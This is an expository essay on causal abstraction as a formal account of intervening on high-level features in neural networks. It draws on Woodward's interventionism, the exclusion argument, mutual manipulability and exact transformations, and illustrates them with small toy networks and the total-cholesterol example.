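# Causal abstraction as a formal account of interventions on high-level network variables

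## Causal models, network features and fat-handed interventions

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Scientists have applied it to weather patterns, brains and epidemics, where they want to reason about a few large-scale quantities rather than millions of small ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, use it for the same purpose. They use a short algorithm with a handful of variables (the high-level model) to summarise a neuron-by-neuron description of the network (the low-level model).

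Researchers often claim that a network has learned a feature, such as whether a film review is favourable, and that this feature causes the network's output. Their evidence is an experiment in which they change the feature and observe the output. But a feature consists of neuron activations, so changing it means changing neurons that have effects of their own, and it becomes unclear what the experiment establishes about the feature. Causal abstraction offers a definition of intervening on a feature. Judging that definition requires exact definitions of a causal model and an intervention.

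### Causal models and hard interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. Input variables depend on nothing, so their mechanisms are constants. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every mechanism. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the model has exactly one solution.

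Their smallest example has two variables. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and its mechanism sets it to 0. Y is True if X is greater than 5 and False otherwise. The solution is X = 0 and Y = False.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Setting X to 7 makes Y True, but setting Y to True leaves X at 0, because the mechanism of X does not involve Y. In the model, this asymmetry is what it means for X to cause Y and not the reverse.

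Intervening is different from observing. Low air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings storms. Seeing the needle fall is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down by hand is not, because the push cuts the needle's dependence on the pressure. A causal model represents the push by replacing the equation that relates the needle to the pressure with a fixed value for the needle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl based his account of causation on this kind of replacement.

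### Clean and fat-handed interventions

Pearl's operation is a stipulation: one equation goes out and another comes in. A real experimenter has to bring the change about by some means, and the means can have effects of its own. The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, therefore treats the intervention as a further variable, I, with causes and effects like any other. If I is to test whether X causes Y, it has to meet four conditions:

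- I alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves every other cause of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

An intervention that meets all four conditions is clean, or what Woodward calls "surgical". If Y changes under a clean intervention, the change in X must have caused it.

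Woodward's example of a failure is a drug trial. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but they recover faster because receiving treatment has a placebo effect. She has changed whether the patients take the drug, as she intended, but she has also changed their expectations, which affect recovery too. This is a fat-handed intervention, one that changes both its target and another variable with its own route to the effect. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, take the term from Richard Scheines and define a fat-handed intervention as one that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths.

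The usual remedy in medicine is to give the control group a sugar pill, so that both groups have the same expectations but only one takes the drug. This works because the experimenter can change whether patients take the drug without changing whether they expect to get better.

### A neural network as a causal model

A neural network fits the definition of a causal model without idealisation. Each neuron is a variable whose value, its activation, is a real number. The neuron's mechanism takes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the result. In one network that Geiger and colleagues construct by hand, this function is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has eight input neurons and two output neurons, one for True and one for False, and its answer is the label of the output neuron with the larger activation.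 The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector h = (h₁, …, hₙ), called the hidden state.

Researchers can also use larger components as the graph's nodes, such as a language model's attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Either way, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out, the graph fully explains how any valid input becomes an output. The network has no unmeasured factors like those that might influence both treatment and recovery in a drug trial, and an experimenter can measure and set every neuron exactly.

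The low-level causal facts are all available, but people lack a description of them that they can understand. Features are meant to provide one. A feature is a quantity computed from the activations, a function f(h) of the hidden state. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, f(h) = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ, which measures how far the hidden state extends along the direction w. Features seldom coincide with single neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they help represent several concepts. It is an open empirical question whether directions are enough to describe everything a network represents. Geiger and colleagues think it is too restrictive to assume they are, and cite "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as a case where the assumption fails.

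Reading a feature off the activations does not show that the network uses it. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict a property of the input from the hidden state. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Millière and Buckner) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the point formally with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no causal role.

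Researchers therefore turn to interventions. The crudest is ablation, which disables some neurons to see what gets worse. Activation patching is more informative. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe running the network on one input and storing its activations, then running it on another input while overwriting some activations with the stored ones, and observing the output. In the language of causal models, this is a hard intervention on the overwritten neurons because it replaces their mechanisms with constants from the first run. All later layers compute as usual.

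A network from the 2021 paper that adds three numbers, x, y and z, illustrates what a patch can test. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y and holds the result at some location L₁. The experimenter runs it on (4, 5, 6) and stores the activations at L₁. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), where the normal output is 6, and overwrites L₁ with the stored activations during the run. The output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if L₁ holds x + y, but 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if it holds only x.

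Patches can target parts of a network ranging from whole layers to single neurons. They can also target a linear subspace of the hidden state h, as small as a single direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this as a generalisation of patching whole components. Patching a single direction changes the part of h that lies along it and keeps the perpendicular part. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) observes that patching one neuron is the special case in which the direction is that neuron's axis.

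### Why nobody can set a feature alone

Patching a single neuron, unlike patching a feature, is about as clean as an intervention can be. Overwriting h₁ breaks its dependence on the previous layer and otherwise changes only what h₁ affects.

In a network where h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2 and the output is y = h₁ + h₂, suppose an experimenter wants to set the feature f = h₁ + h₂ to 5. She could add f to the causal model as an extra variable with the mechanism h₁ + h₂, then replace that mechanism with the constant 5. The formalism permits this, but the result is useless because y is computed from h₁ and h₂, not from f. The output stays at 3, and the model now has a "sum" of 5 over two neurons that add up to 3. Woodward distinguishes interventions that are merely stipulated from interventions that must be possible, in the sense of having a coherent description. Setting f to 5 without changing the neurons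 has no coherent description. To get f = 5, she needs neuron values that add up to 5, such as (3, 2) or (1, 4).

Since f is a function of h, two hidden states with different values of f must differ. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. A high-level variable supervenes on low-level ones if it cannot change unless at least one of them does. A low-level state that gives the high-level variable a particular value is called a realizer of that value, so (3, 2) and (1, 4) are both realizers of f = 5. But both neurons can change without changing f, as when h moves from (3, 2) to (1, 4) and f stays at 5.

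Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate the consequence with the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding supervenes on events in the plant's cells, including a release of potassium and a drop in pressure, so a touch cannot cause the folding without changing the cells. They show that every cause of a supervening variable also causes at least one variable in its base, by a path that does not run through the supervening variable. The proof assumes that the relation between the levels is not itself causal, which most philosophers of mechanism accept. They were concerned with interventions on a whole that test for effects on its own parts, but the same reasoning creates a problem for network experiments, because the neurons that realize a feature have their own connections to the output. An intervention on the feature reaches the output through those neurons, which violates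 Woodward's second condition. Nothing like a placebo control can isolate the feature's effect, because a feature and its realizers do not vary separately.

### Three objections under one name

The objection that feature experiments are fat-handed covers three complaints that are easy to confuse. A network with two hidden neurons, starting at h = (1, 1), is enough to distinguish them.

**The realizer objection** is that changing a high-level variable always changes its realizers, so no intervention can change that variable alone. Let f = h₁ + h₂ and y = h₁ + h₂. To raise f from 2 to 4, an experimenter can move the neurons to (3, 1), (2, 2) or (1, 3). Each choice gives y = 4, so f still predicts the output correctly, but each also changes at least one neuron with its own connection to y. The objection applies to any feature that supervenes on neurons, however careful the experiment. Philosophers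 have concluded from it that higher-level variables cause nothing (the exclusion argument), and Woodward has amended his definition in reply. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead treat a persistent failure to find any surgical cause of a variable as evidence that the low-level variables constitute it, and *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain relations between levels without causation between them.

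**The ambiguity objection** is that an experimenter can set a high-level variable to the same value through different realizers, with different effects. If f = h₁ + h₂ as before but y = 2h₁ + h₂, then setting f to 4 through (h₁, h₂) = (3, 1) gives y = 7, and setting it through (1, 3) gives y = 5, so setting f to 4 does not determine y.

This problem is older than its application to networks. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate it with total cholesterol, which combines HDL, which prevents heart disease in their example, and LDL, which causes it. In their invented figures, a "medium" total carries a 0.1 probability of heart disease if HDL is high and LDL is low, and 0.8 if HDL is low and LDL is high. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could lower the risk or raise it. A randomised trial would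 not expose the problem, because it would measure only the effect of the drug or diet the researchers used and would not show that another drug would have given a different result.

A high-level intervention can have a definite effect on one variable and an ambiguous effect on another. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol level give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect determinate. But the same intervention has no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone.

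**The side-effect objection** is that setting one feature also changes another feature that affects the output. Let f = h₁ − h₂ and g = h₁ + h₂, and let the output be y = g. At (1, 1) the values are f = 0, g = 2 and y = 2. An experimenter raises f to 2 by setting h₁ to 3. This also raises g to 4, which increases the output to 4, but she wrongly attributes the increase to f. If she had set the neurons to (2, 0) instead, f would have reached 2 with g and y unchanged. The drug trial has the same problem, with f as the drug and g as the patients' expectations. The mistake is easy to make with polysemantic neurons such as h₁, which contributes to both features.

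Someone who had never thought of g would call the same case ambiguous, because two ways of setting f to 2 produce different outputs. The two objections overlap, but an experimenter who knows about g can tell which realizer to avoid, while one who can't name a second feature knows only that the realizers produce different outputs.

The objections need different answers. The realizer objection applies to every possible experiment on f, so better technique cannot answer it. Answering it requires an argument about whether a variable's own realizers should count as "other" variables. The ambiguity objection requires either a demonstration that the realizers agree in their effects or a rule about which of them an experimenter may use. To answer the side-effect objection, the experimenter needs a way to change one feature while holding the others fixed, which requires an account of what the other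 features are. Answering one objection does not answer the rest. For example, the network with y = h₁ + h₂ has no ambiguity but is still open to the realizer objection. A definition of intervention that permitted changes in realizers would still not settle whether to expect 7 or 5 from the network with y = 2h₁ + h₂.

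## Can a variable be a cause if its realizers change with it?

The realizer objection descends from an older argument about minds, known as the exclusion argument. Suppose that deciding to raise an arm supervenes on a brain process, and that this process makes the arm rise. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the brain process is already enough to move the arm, so the decision adds nothing unless the movement has two sufficient causes every time. His argument's conclusion, that mental states have no physical effects, is a form of epiphenomenalism.

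The same argument applies to a network, with a feature f in place of the decision, the hidden state h in place of the brain process, and the output y in place of the movement. If anything, it is harder to resist for networks. For minds, it relies on the thesis that every physical effect in the universe has a sufficient physical cause, whereas the corresponding thesis for a network is true by construction, because the activations of one layer determine those of the next.

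Some philosophers hoped that Woodward's account of causation would answer the argument. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober claimed in 2007 that scientists can use interventions to test which effects a higher-level property has, so nobody could rule out those effects by reasoning alone. Baumgartner replied in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* (2010) that Woodward's own definitions imply the exclusion conclusion.

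### From Woodward's definitions to exclusion

Woodward's 2003 account defines interventions and causes in terms of each other. An intervention must meet four conditions. X causes Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all variables in the set that are not on a path from X to Y stay fixed. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, but if no such intervention is possible, X does not cause Y.

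The argument has three premises:

- Woodward's account of causation is correct.
- f supervenes on h but is not identical to it.
- h causes y.

Since f supervenes on h and supervenience is not a causal relation, neither variable causes the other. The path from h to y therefore does not run through f, so h is a separate cause of y that an intervention on f must leave unchanged. But f cannot change unless h does, so no intervention on f with respect to y is possible, and it follows that f does not cause y.

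Requiring off-path variables to stay fixed gives the same result. In the network where f and y both equal h₁ + h₂, suppose h starts at (1, 1). To test whether f causes y, an experimenter would have to raise f from 2 to 4 while keeping h₁ and h₂ at 1.

Kim's argument needs the further premise that effects do not routinely have two sufficient causes. Baumgartner can do without this premise because his conclusion follows from Woodward's definition of an intervention.

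Leaving the neurons out of the causal graph and drawing only features does not solve the problem, because Woodward makes the definition of a cause relative to a chosen set of variables, but not the definition of an intervention. An intervention on f must be independent of every other cause of y, including those missing from the graph. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013), Baumgartner considers requiring independence only from the causes in the graph, and finds that the relaxed definition no longer distinguishes causes from correlates. For example, suppose someone pushes a barometer's needle down whenever the air pressure falls. In a graph that omits air pressure, the push would count as an intervention, storms would follow it, and the needle would therefore count as a cause of storms.

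Another possible gap is that the conclusion covers only the effects of the supervenience base, so, as Baumgartner notes, one mental state might still cause another. By analogy, f might cause the label that the output neurons encode, even if it does not cause their activations. But in a network, changing h changes the label as well as the activations, so h also causes the label by Woodward's definition, and the argument applies again.

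Baumgartner does not accept the conclusion. He thinks that whether higher-level properties have physical effects is a question for science, and he takes the argument to show that one of the premises is false. Either Woodward's account is too restrictive, or higher-level properties are not distinct from their realizers.

### Woodward's amendment

Shapiro and Sober thought the exclusion argument relied on the wrong controls. They held that a scientist testing whether X causes Y should hold fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not the realizers of X. A comparison in which X changes but its realizers do not is impossible, so it has no bearing on whether X causes anything.

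Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, agrees that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. He had earlier suggested that causal claims "lack a clear sense" if no coherent intervention corresponds to them. On that view "f causes y" would be ill-formed, whereas his 2003 definitions make it false. In 2011 he changed the definitions. As Baumgartner sets them out, the amended conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y are:

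- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
- I is independent of all causes of Y except those on a path through X or through such a variable.

The intervention I must still cause X and override its usual causes. The definition of a cause needs a matching exemption, which Woodward describes but does not write out in full. In Baumgartner's reconstruction, an experimenter testing whether X causes Y no longer has to hold fixed the variables related to X or Y by supervenience or definition. Blanchard (2023) calls Woodward's proposal the most influential of several attempts to defend interventionism against the charge of exclusion.

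Under the amended definition, changing the neurons (h₁, h₂) from (1, 1) to (3, 1) is an intervention on f = h₁ + h₂. The paths to y run through h₁ and h₂, which the definition allows because they are f's realizers. The output y rises from 2 to 4, so f causes y.

Woodward supports the exemption with two comparisons. Nobody would measure the effect of total cholesterol by trying to change the total while holding HDL and LDL fixed. Medical researchers also do not try to hold a drug's chemistry fixed while they vary whether patients take the drug, and they do not conclude from this that drugs have no effect.

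In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) says that a single intervention in such an experiment changes the upper-level variable and its realizer at the same time, and that the two changes must be consistent. He denies that the realizer is a potential confounder, meaning a variable that could make X look like a cause of Y when X is not one. The patients' expectations in the drug trial are a confounder because patients can have them without taking the drug, whereas the neurons cannot add up to 4 without f being 4.

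Alexander Gebharter argued that the theory of causal Bayesian networks, graphs that link causal structure to probabilities, vindicates the exclusion argument. In *Anti-reductionist Interventionism*, Stern and Eva reply that his argument relies on unmotivated assumptions about how such graphs relate to causal relevance. They also use Bayesian networks to build a theory of causal inference for systems with several levels.

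Woodward's exemption seems right when f and y are the same sum. It is less obviously right in the side-effect example, where f = h₁ − h₂, y = h₁ + h₂ and the experimenter raises both f and y by increasing h₁. Every path from her intervention to the output runs through h₁, which is one of f's realizers. If nothing else counts as a cause of y, this is a permissible intervention on f, and f counts as a cause of y under the definition even though y depends only on the sum. If g = h₁ + h₂ counts as a cause in its own right, an intervention on f must leave g unchanged, and therefore y too, so f does not count as a cause. The amended definition gives the right answer only if we already know that g belongs among the causes.

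### What no experiment can show

Baumgartner accepts that the amendment makes higher-level causation possible, but argues that experiments still cannot establish it. If an amended intervention on f changes y, f and h may both cause y, or h alone may cause y while f merely changes along with it. Only an experiment that changed f while holding h fixed could distinguish these hypotheses, and supervenience makes that experiment impossible. Therefore, for every causal graph with an arrow from f to y, there is a graph without that arrow that fits every possible experiment equally well.

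The amended theory nevertheless always selects the graph with the arrow, and Baumgartner considers two readings of this preference. It could be a claim about the world, that supervening variables never merely accompany their realizers' effects, but he sees no argument for such a sweeping claim. Or it could be a convention for drawing graphs. A convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would then work just as well, and it would favour the epiphenomenalist.

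According to Baumgartner, Woodward replied in 2011 that it is a mistake to ask which graph is true. A basic principle of Woodward's theory is that causal structures differ only if some intervention would have different results. The two graphs imply the same results for every possible intervention, so they represent the same causal structure. Baumgartner objects that this turns a dispute about what mental states do into a dispute about notation. He has a point about minds, because the philosophers he is answering believe that mental properties are something over and above their physical realizers, and they wanted evidence that such properties make a contribution.

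This matters much less for a feature defined as f = h₁ + h₂. Baumgartner treats total cholesterol as harmless because it is just the sum of HDL and LDL. Claims about the total and about its components describe the same physiological process at different levels of detail, so the components cannot confound a test of the total. He says the same about the drug and its chemistry. He worries only about properties that do not reduce to their realizers, and a function of the activations does reduce to them. So even by his standards, a change in the neurons along with such a feature is no reason to distrust the experiment.

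The drawback is that the feature has no influence beyond that of its neurons. Most interpretability researchers could accept this, since they are looking for a shorter description of the network, not an extra force inside it. No experiment can show that f contributes something that h does not, but an experiment can show whether f is an adequate summary of h, for instance by checking whether (3, 1) and (1, 3), which both give f = 4, lead to the same output. Experiments can also distinguish between two hypotheses about what f summarises, because these may imply different results for some intervention, whereas the two rival graphs implied the same result for every possible intervention.

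The amended theory restricts what a feature can directly affect, even for someone who believes that the feature has causal powers of its own. Baumgartner shows that a supervening variable directly causes only the first effects outside its supervenience base. Beyond those effects, its influence coincides with that of its realizers. In a network where each layer feeds only into the next, a feature of layer 5 can directly affect layer 6, but it can reach the output only through layer 6.

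### The same dispute about mechanisms

Philosophers of neuroscience reached the same problem by asking which parts of a system belong to the mechanism for something the system does. When a person completes a word, many things happen in the brain, and only some of them are part of completing the word. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver called the relation between an activity and the parts of its mechanism constitutive relevance, and proposed mutual manipulability as a test for it. By this test, a part's activity is relevant if scientists can change the whole activity by intervening on the part, and change the part's activity by intervening on the whole.

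Craver based the test on two kinds of experiment. In a bottom-up experiment, scientists stimulate or inhibit a part and observe the whole. In a top-down experiment, they activate the whole, for example by giving someone a task, and observe the part. He also used the test to rule parts out of a mechanism. Blood flow in the brain rises during cognitive tasks, which is what MRI scanners detect, but preventing the rise would not stop a person from performing the task, so the blood flow is not part of the mechanism. Interpretability researchers combine similar experiments when they record which components become active during a task and then ablate them.

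Craver required both experiments to use clean interventions in Woodward's sense. Top-down experiments cannot meet this requirement, for the same reason that no touch can fold the Mimosa's leaves without also acting on its cells. Romero, in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, describes an inconsistent triad: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's test, and the arguments that causation between levels is incoherent. He keeps all three by reinterpreting the experiments as fat-handed interventions that affect both levels.

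Baumgartner and Gebharter show that under Woodward's 2003 definitions, Craver's test implies that nothing is constitutively relevant to anything. They also show that the amended definitions make the top-down interventions legitimate, but the whole and its parts then count as causes of each other, which contradicts the usual view that constitution is not causation.

The same problem arises in a network where f = h₁ + h₂. An experimenter can change h₁ by intervening on f and change f by intervening on h₁, so the amended definition makes the sum a cause of one of its own terms. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid this kind of result by requiring that X causes Y only if some intervention can change X strictly before Y changes. Because f and h₁ always change at the same time, neither causes the other, but f can still cause something in a later layer.

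*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, argues that there must be something wrong with the claim that the top-down experiments are impossible, because scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time. The critics accept that scientists give people tasks and watch their neurons respond, but they deny that these manipulations are clean. The fact that the manipulations are common is no evidence that they are clean. Kistler (2025) also starts from the position that Woodward's requirements make mutual manipulability impossible.

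Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 by changing what the top-down experiment intervenes on. They treat the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and say that a component belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between them. A top-down intervention is then just a clean intervention on the input, which poses no special difficulty. Their test combines three findings:

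- Inhibiting the component while the input is present alters or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the component produces the output.
- Presenting the input produces both the component's activity and the output.

They add a matching condition, which requires the activity that experimenters produce or suppress to be the same kind of activity that occurs when they present the input, and to fall in an overlapping range.

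Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this gives up what Craver wanted. A component between an input and an output is an ordinary intermediate cause, so constitution is no longer a separate relation. Passing the test is also supposed to be sufficient but not necessary for being a component, so failing it can no longer rule out anything, including blood flow. Craver and his co-authors concede that removing one kidney may not disturb how the body regulates its fluids, because the other compensates, even though both kidneys are components.

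Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a component passes the test even though the input never influences the output through it. The input and output are connected by a second route, and a background condition can take three values. The component responds to the input only under the third value, and the output depends on the component only under the first two. Experimenters who happen to run their tests under different background conditions therefore obtain all three findings. An interpretability researcher who records a component on one set of texts and ablates it on another runs the same risk. The remedy they describe is to keep the background stable, block the other route, and check whether changing the input still changes the output.

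The 2021 reply has a more basic limitation for features. It avoids the problem by removing the supervening variable, since the component realizes neither the input nor the output. A claim about a feature reintroduces a supervening variable between the input and the output, which again raises the question of what an intervention on that variable may change.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer to define constitution by the impossibility of clean interventions. On their No De-Coupling theory, a phenomenon's constituents belong to a minimal set of its parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also causes something in the set. This must remain true however many further causes researchers discover. Woodward objects to calling these shared causes "common causes", because an experimenter must be able to fix the two effects of a common cause independently. Baumgartner and Casini reply that their argument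 doesn't depend on the label.

For f = h₁ + h₂, their theory picks out h₁ and h₂ and leaves out any neuron with no weight in the sum. This is correct, but it would be just as correct if h₁ and h₂ had been chosen at random. Unbreakable coupling shows which neurons make up a feature, but not whether the feature matters to the output.

### What may change along with the target

If an intervention on a feature may change the feature's realizers, an account of such interventions has to specify which changes it allows. Exempting the whole supervenience base allows too much, because the experimenter can then raise h₁ − h₂ in a way that also raises h₁ + h₂. Woodward's later requirement, that the realizer change consistently with the feature, does not settle which changes to allow either. In the earlier network with y = 2h₁ + h₂, it permits both (3, 1), which gives y = 7, and (1, 3), which gives y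 = 5.

Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that interventions on aggregated variables in general, not just in that network, typically have ill-defined effects for this reason. Better experimental controls would not remove the ambiguity. For total cholesterol, *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* (2022) observes that it remains even without confounding or random error.

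A formal account therefore has to state, for each value of a high-level variable, which low-level changes count as setting the variable to that value. It also has to justify that choice independently of the experiment's result. Otherwise a researcher who wanted f = 4 to produce an output of 7 could declare that only (3, 1) counts.

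## One high-level intervention as a family of low-level interventions

In causal abstraction, a researcher first states which low-level changes count as setting a high-level variable, then checks whether the two models give the same results. The models must satisfy a relation called exact transformation, which Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced for scientific models in general in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). One of their examples is a gas. A litre of it contains about 10²² particles, and nobody tracks each one to work out how heating affects the pressure. They wanted to know when a model containing only temperature and pressure gives the same results as a model of all the particles.

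### Two maps and one equation

Let M be the low-level model and M* the high-level model. The abstraction map τ takes a complete state of M to a state of M*. For the gas, τ computes the temperature and pressure from the motions of the particles. The intervention map ω takes interventions on M to interventions on M*. The researcher uses ω to declare that a particular change to the particles' motions counts as, say, setting the temperature to 300 kelvin.

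Geiger and colleagues give a version without probabilities, which suits neural networks. Write M_I for the low-level model after an intervention I, and Solve(M_I) for its solution. M* is an exact transformation of M under τ and ω if every intervention I that ω covers satisfies

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I)).

On the left, an experimenter intervenes on the neurons, runs the network and summarises the result with τ. On the right, she performs the corresponding intervention on the high-level model and runs it. Both procedures must produce the same high-level state.

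The 2017 definition compares probability distributions instead of single states because its models include random noise. It also requires only that some suitable ω exists, whereas the 2025 definition applies to a particular pair of maps. Geiger and colleagues consider this second difference inessential, but it affects what a researcher has to commit to, because ω is the whole claim about which manipulations count as setting a feature.

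ω must be surjective, meaning that every high-level intervention under consideration has at least one corresponding low-level intervention. This rules out setting a "sum" to 5 while the two neurons it summarizes add up to 3, since no change to the neurons corresponds to that intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues describe surjectivity as a way of keeping the high-level model rooted in reality. If people can carry out the low-level interventions, they can carry out the high-level ones too.

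The map ω must also preserve order. One intervention extends another if it sets the same variables to the same values and possibly sets other variables. If J extends I, then ω(J) must extend ω(I).

For example, a small network might have two neurons, a₁ and a₂, that are both 0 unless someone changes them, and a feature S = a₁ + a₂. Setting a₁ to 4 and leaving a₂ alone gives S = 4. The experimenter can then set a₂ to 1 without undoing the first step, which gives S = 5. If the first step counted as setting S to 4, the two steps would conflict at the high level even though they are compatible at the low level. Rubenstein and colleagues use an example of this form to argue for order preservation. Under that requirement, if ω is defined for all the interventions that fix both neurons, it cannot map fixing a₁ alone to an intervention on S.

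The other example concerns two variables that always cancel, so their sum is 0 when nobody intervenes. Without order preservation, ω could map the untouched low-level system to the high-level intervention "set the sum to 0", and the equation would still hold. The high-level model would then wrongly imply that somebody had intervened on the system.

### Why the members of a family must agree

Usually ω maps many low-level interventions to the same high-level one. Rubenstein and colleagues deliberately allow this, because a one-to-one ω would limit how much simpler the high-level model could be. The intervention family of a high-level intervention K is the set of all low-level interventions that ω maps to K.

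A restriction on these families follows directly from the equation. Suppose that I and J both belong to the family of K, so that ω(I) = ω(J) = K. Then

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_K) = τ(Solve(M_J)).

I and J therefore lead to the same high-level state. Since this is true of any two members, the whole family must agree on the value of every high-level variable, including any between the feature and the output. This agreement condition lets members differ in whatever τ discards, such as the activations of individual neurons. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call their version the abstract invariance condition, under which two low-level values cannot share a high-level value if they have different downstream effects.

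To apply the condition to the small network, give it an output Y and let the high-level model contain only S and Y. The map τ adds up the two neurons and copies Y. The map ω sends "set a₁ to p and a₂ to q" to "set S to p + q". Here are three members of the family for S = 4, with two possible mechanisms for the output:

| Values of (a₁, a₂) | S | Y if Y = a₁ + a₂ | Y if Y = a₁ + 2a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
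| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Under the first mechanism, every low-level intervention in the family gives the same value of Y, and a high-level model in which Y = S is an exact transformation of the network. Under the second, the low-level interventions that set S to 4 give Y values of 4, 6 and 8, so no deterministic high-level model can be exact.

Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for exactness. Suppose a researcher studying the first network proposes a high-level model in which Y = 2S. The three interventions still all give Y = 4, but her model predicts 8. Her claim about S is false, whereas any claim about the effect of setting S to 4 in the second network is ambiguous. Agreement depends only on the network and the two maps, so she can test for it before forming a hypothesis about the high-level mechanism.

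Whether a family agrees also depends on how much detail τ keeps. If the high-level output is whether Y is greater than 3, rather than Y itself, then 4, 6 and 8 all count as True, and the family for S = 4 agrees even in the second network. The family for S = 3 still disagrees, because (3, 0) gives Y = 3, which counts as False, and (0, 3) gives Y = 6, which counts as True. Geiger and colleagues use a more natural example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird pecks at targets of any shade of red. Crimson and scarlet targets have the same effect on its pecking, so merging the shades into a single value, "red", loses nothing that affects the outcome.

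### What replaces the clean manipulation

No single experiment can isolate a feature's effect the way a placebo control isolates a drug's, because changing the feature always changes the neurons too. The agreement condition instead compares experiments that set the feature to the same value through different changes to the neurons, and requires their effects to agree.

Starting from (0, 0), the first intervention in the table raises only a₁, the third raises only a₂, and the second raises both. Any one of them alone can't show whether Y responded to the sum or to a particular neuron. If Y is 4 every time, how S reached 4 made no difference, and knowing S is enough to predict Y. Epidemiologists make a similar assumption when a treatment comes in several versions. They assume that the outcome is the same however the treatment is brought about. According to *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet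 and colleagues, 2026), Donald Rubin stated this in 1986 as part of a broader assumption, and Tyler VanderWeele later isolated it more precisely under the name treatment variation irrelevance.

This is stricter than Woodward's amended definition, which lets an intervention on S change the neurons that realize S. Under that definition, moving the neurons from (0, 0) to (4, 0) legitimately tests whether S causes Y. S passes in both networks because the move raises Y from 0 to 4 in each. Only the comparison with (2, 2) or (0, 4) distinguishes the network that responds to the sum from the one that does not.

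Rubenstein and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that exactness entitles us to regard the high-level variables as causal entities, and not merely as functions of the true causes. But the equation establishes only that the two models make the same predictions about the interventions that ω covers. Someone who thinks that only neurons cause anything can accept every instance of the equation, so the definition offered in reply to the realizer objection does not refute it.

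### Total cholesterol as a real case

The total-cholesterol example of Spirtes and Scheines (2004) is a real-world counterpart of the second network. HDL and LDL have opposite effects on heart disease, so two diets can raise total cholesterol by the same amount while one increases the risk and the other reduces it.

According to Rubenstein and colleagues, this caused confusion. Researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease while others found that it increased the disease. The results could conflict even if every experiment was well run, because the experiments could have used different interventions from the same family. If ω counts both kinds of diet as raising total cholesterol, no model that omits HDL and LDL can be an exact transformation of the model that includes them. Rubenstein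 and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations in general arise from transformations that are not exact.

Other familiar quantities have the same problem. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, ask which policies that affect gross national product should count as interventions on it. They also consider outdoor temperature. A sensor's reading and the regional average largely coincide as long as nobody interferes, but an intervention can make them differ, and only a change in the regional average would noticeably affect tomorrow's weather.

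### Defining the variable by agreement

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) defines a high-level variable by grouping together the low-level states that have the same effects, rather than choosing the variable first and then testing whether its realizers agree. A micro-level manipulation sets all the low-level variables of the cause to a particular state and directly affects nothing else. Two states belong to the same class if each possible outcome has the same probability whichever of the two the manipulation sets. The macro-level cause is the variable whose value is the state's class.

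They define a macro-level intervention that sets C to c as setting the low-level variables to some state i for which C(i) = c. The choice of state does not matter, because all the states in a class have the same effects by construction.

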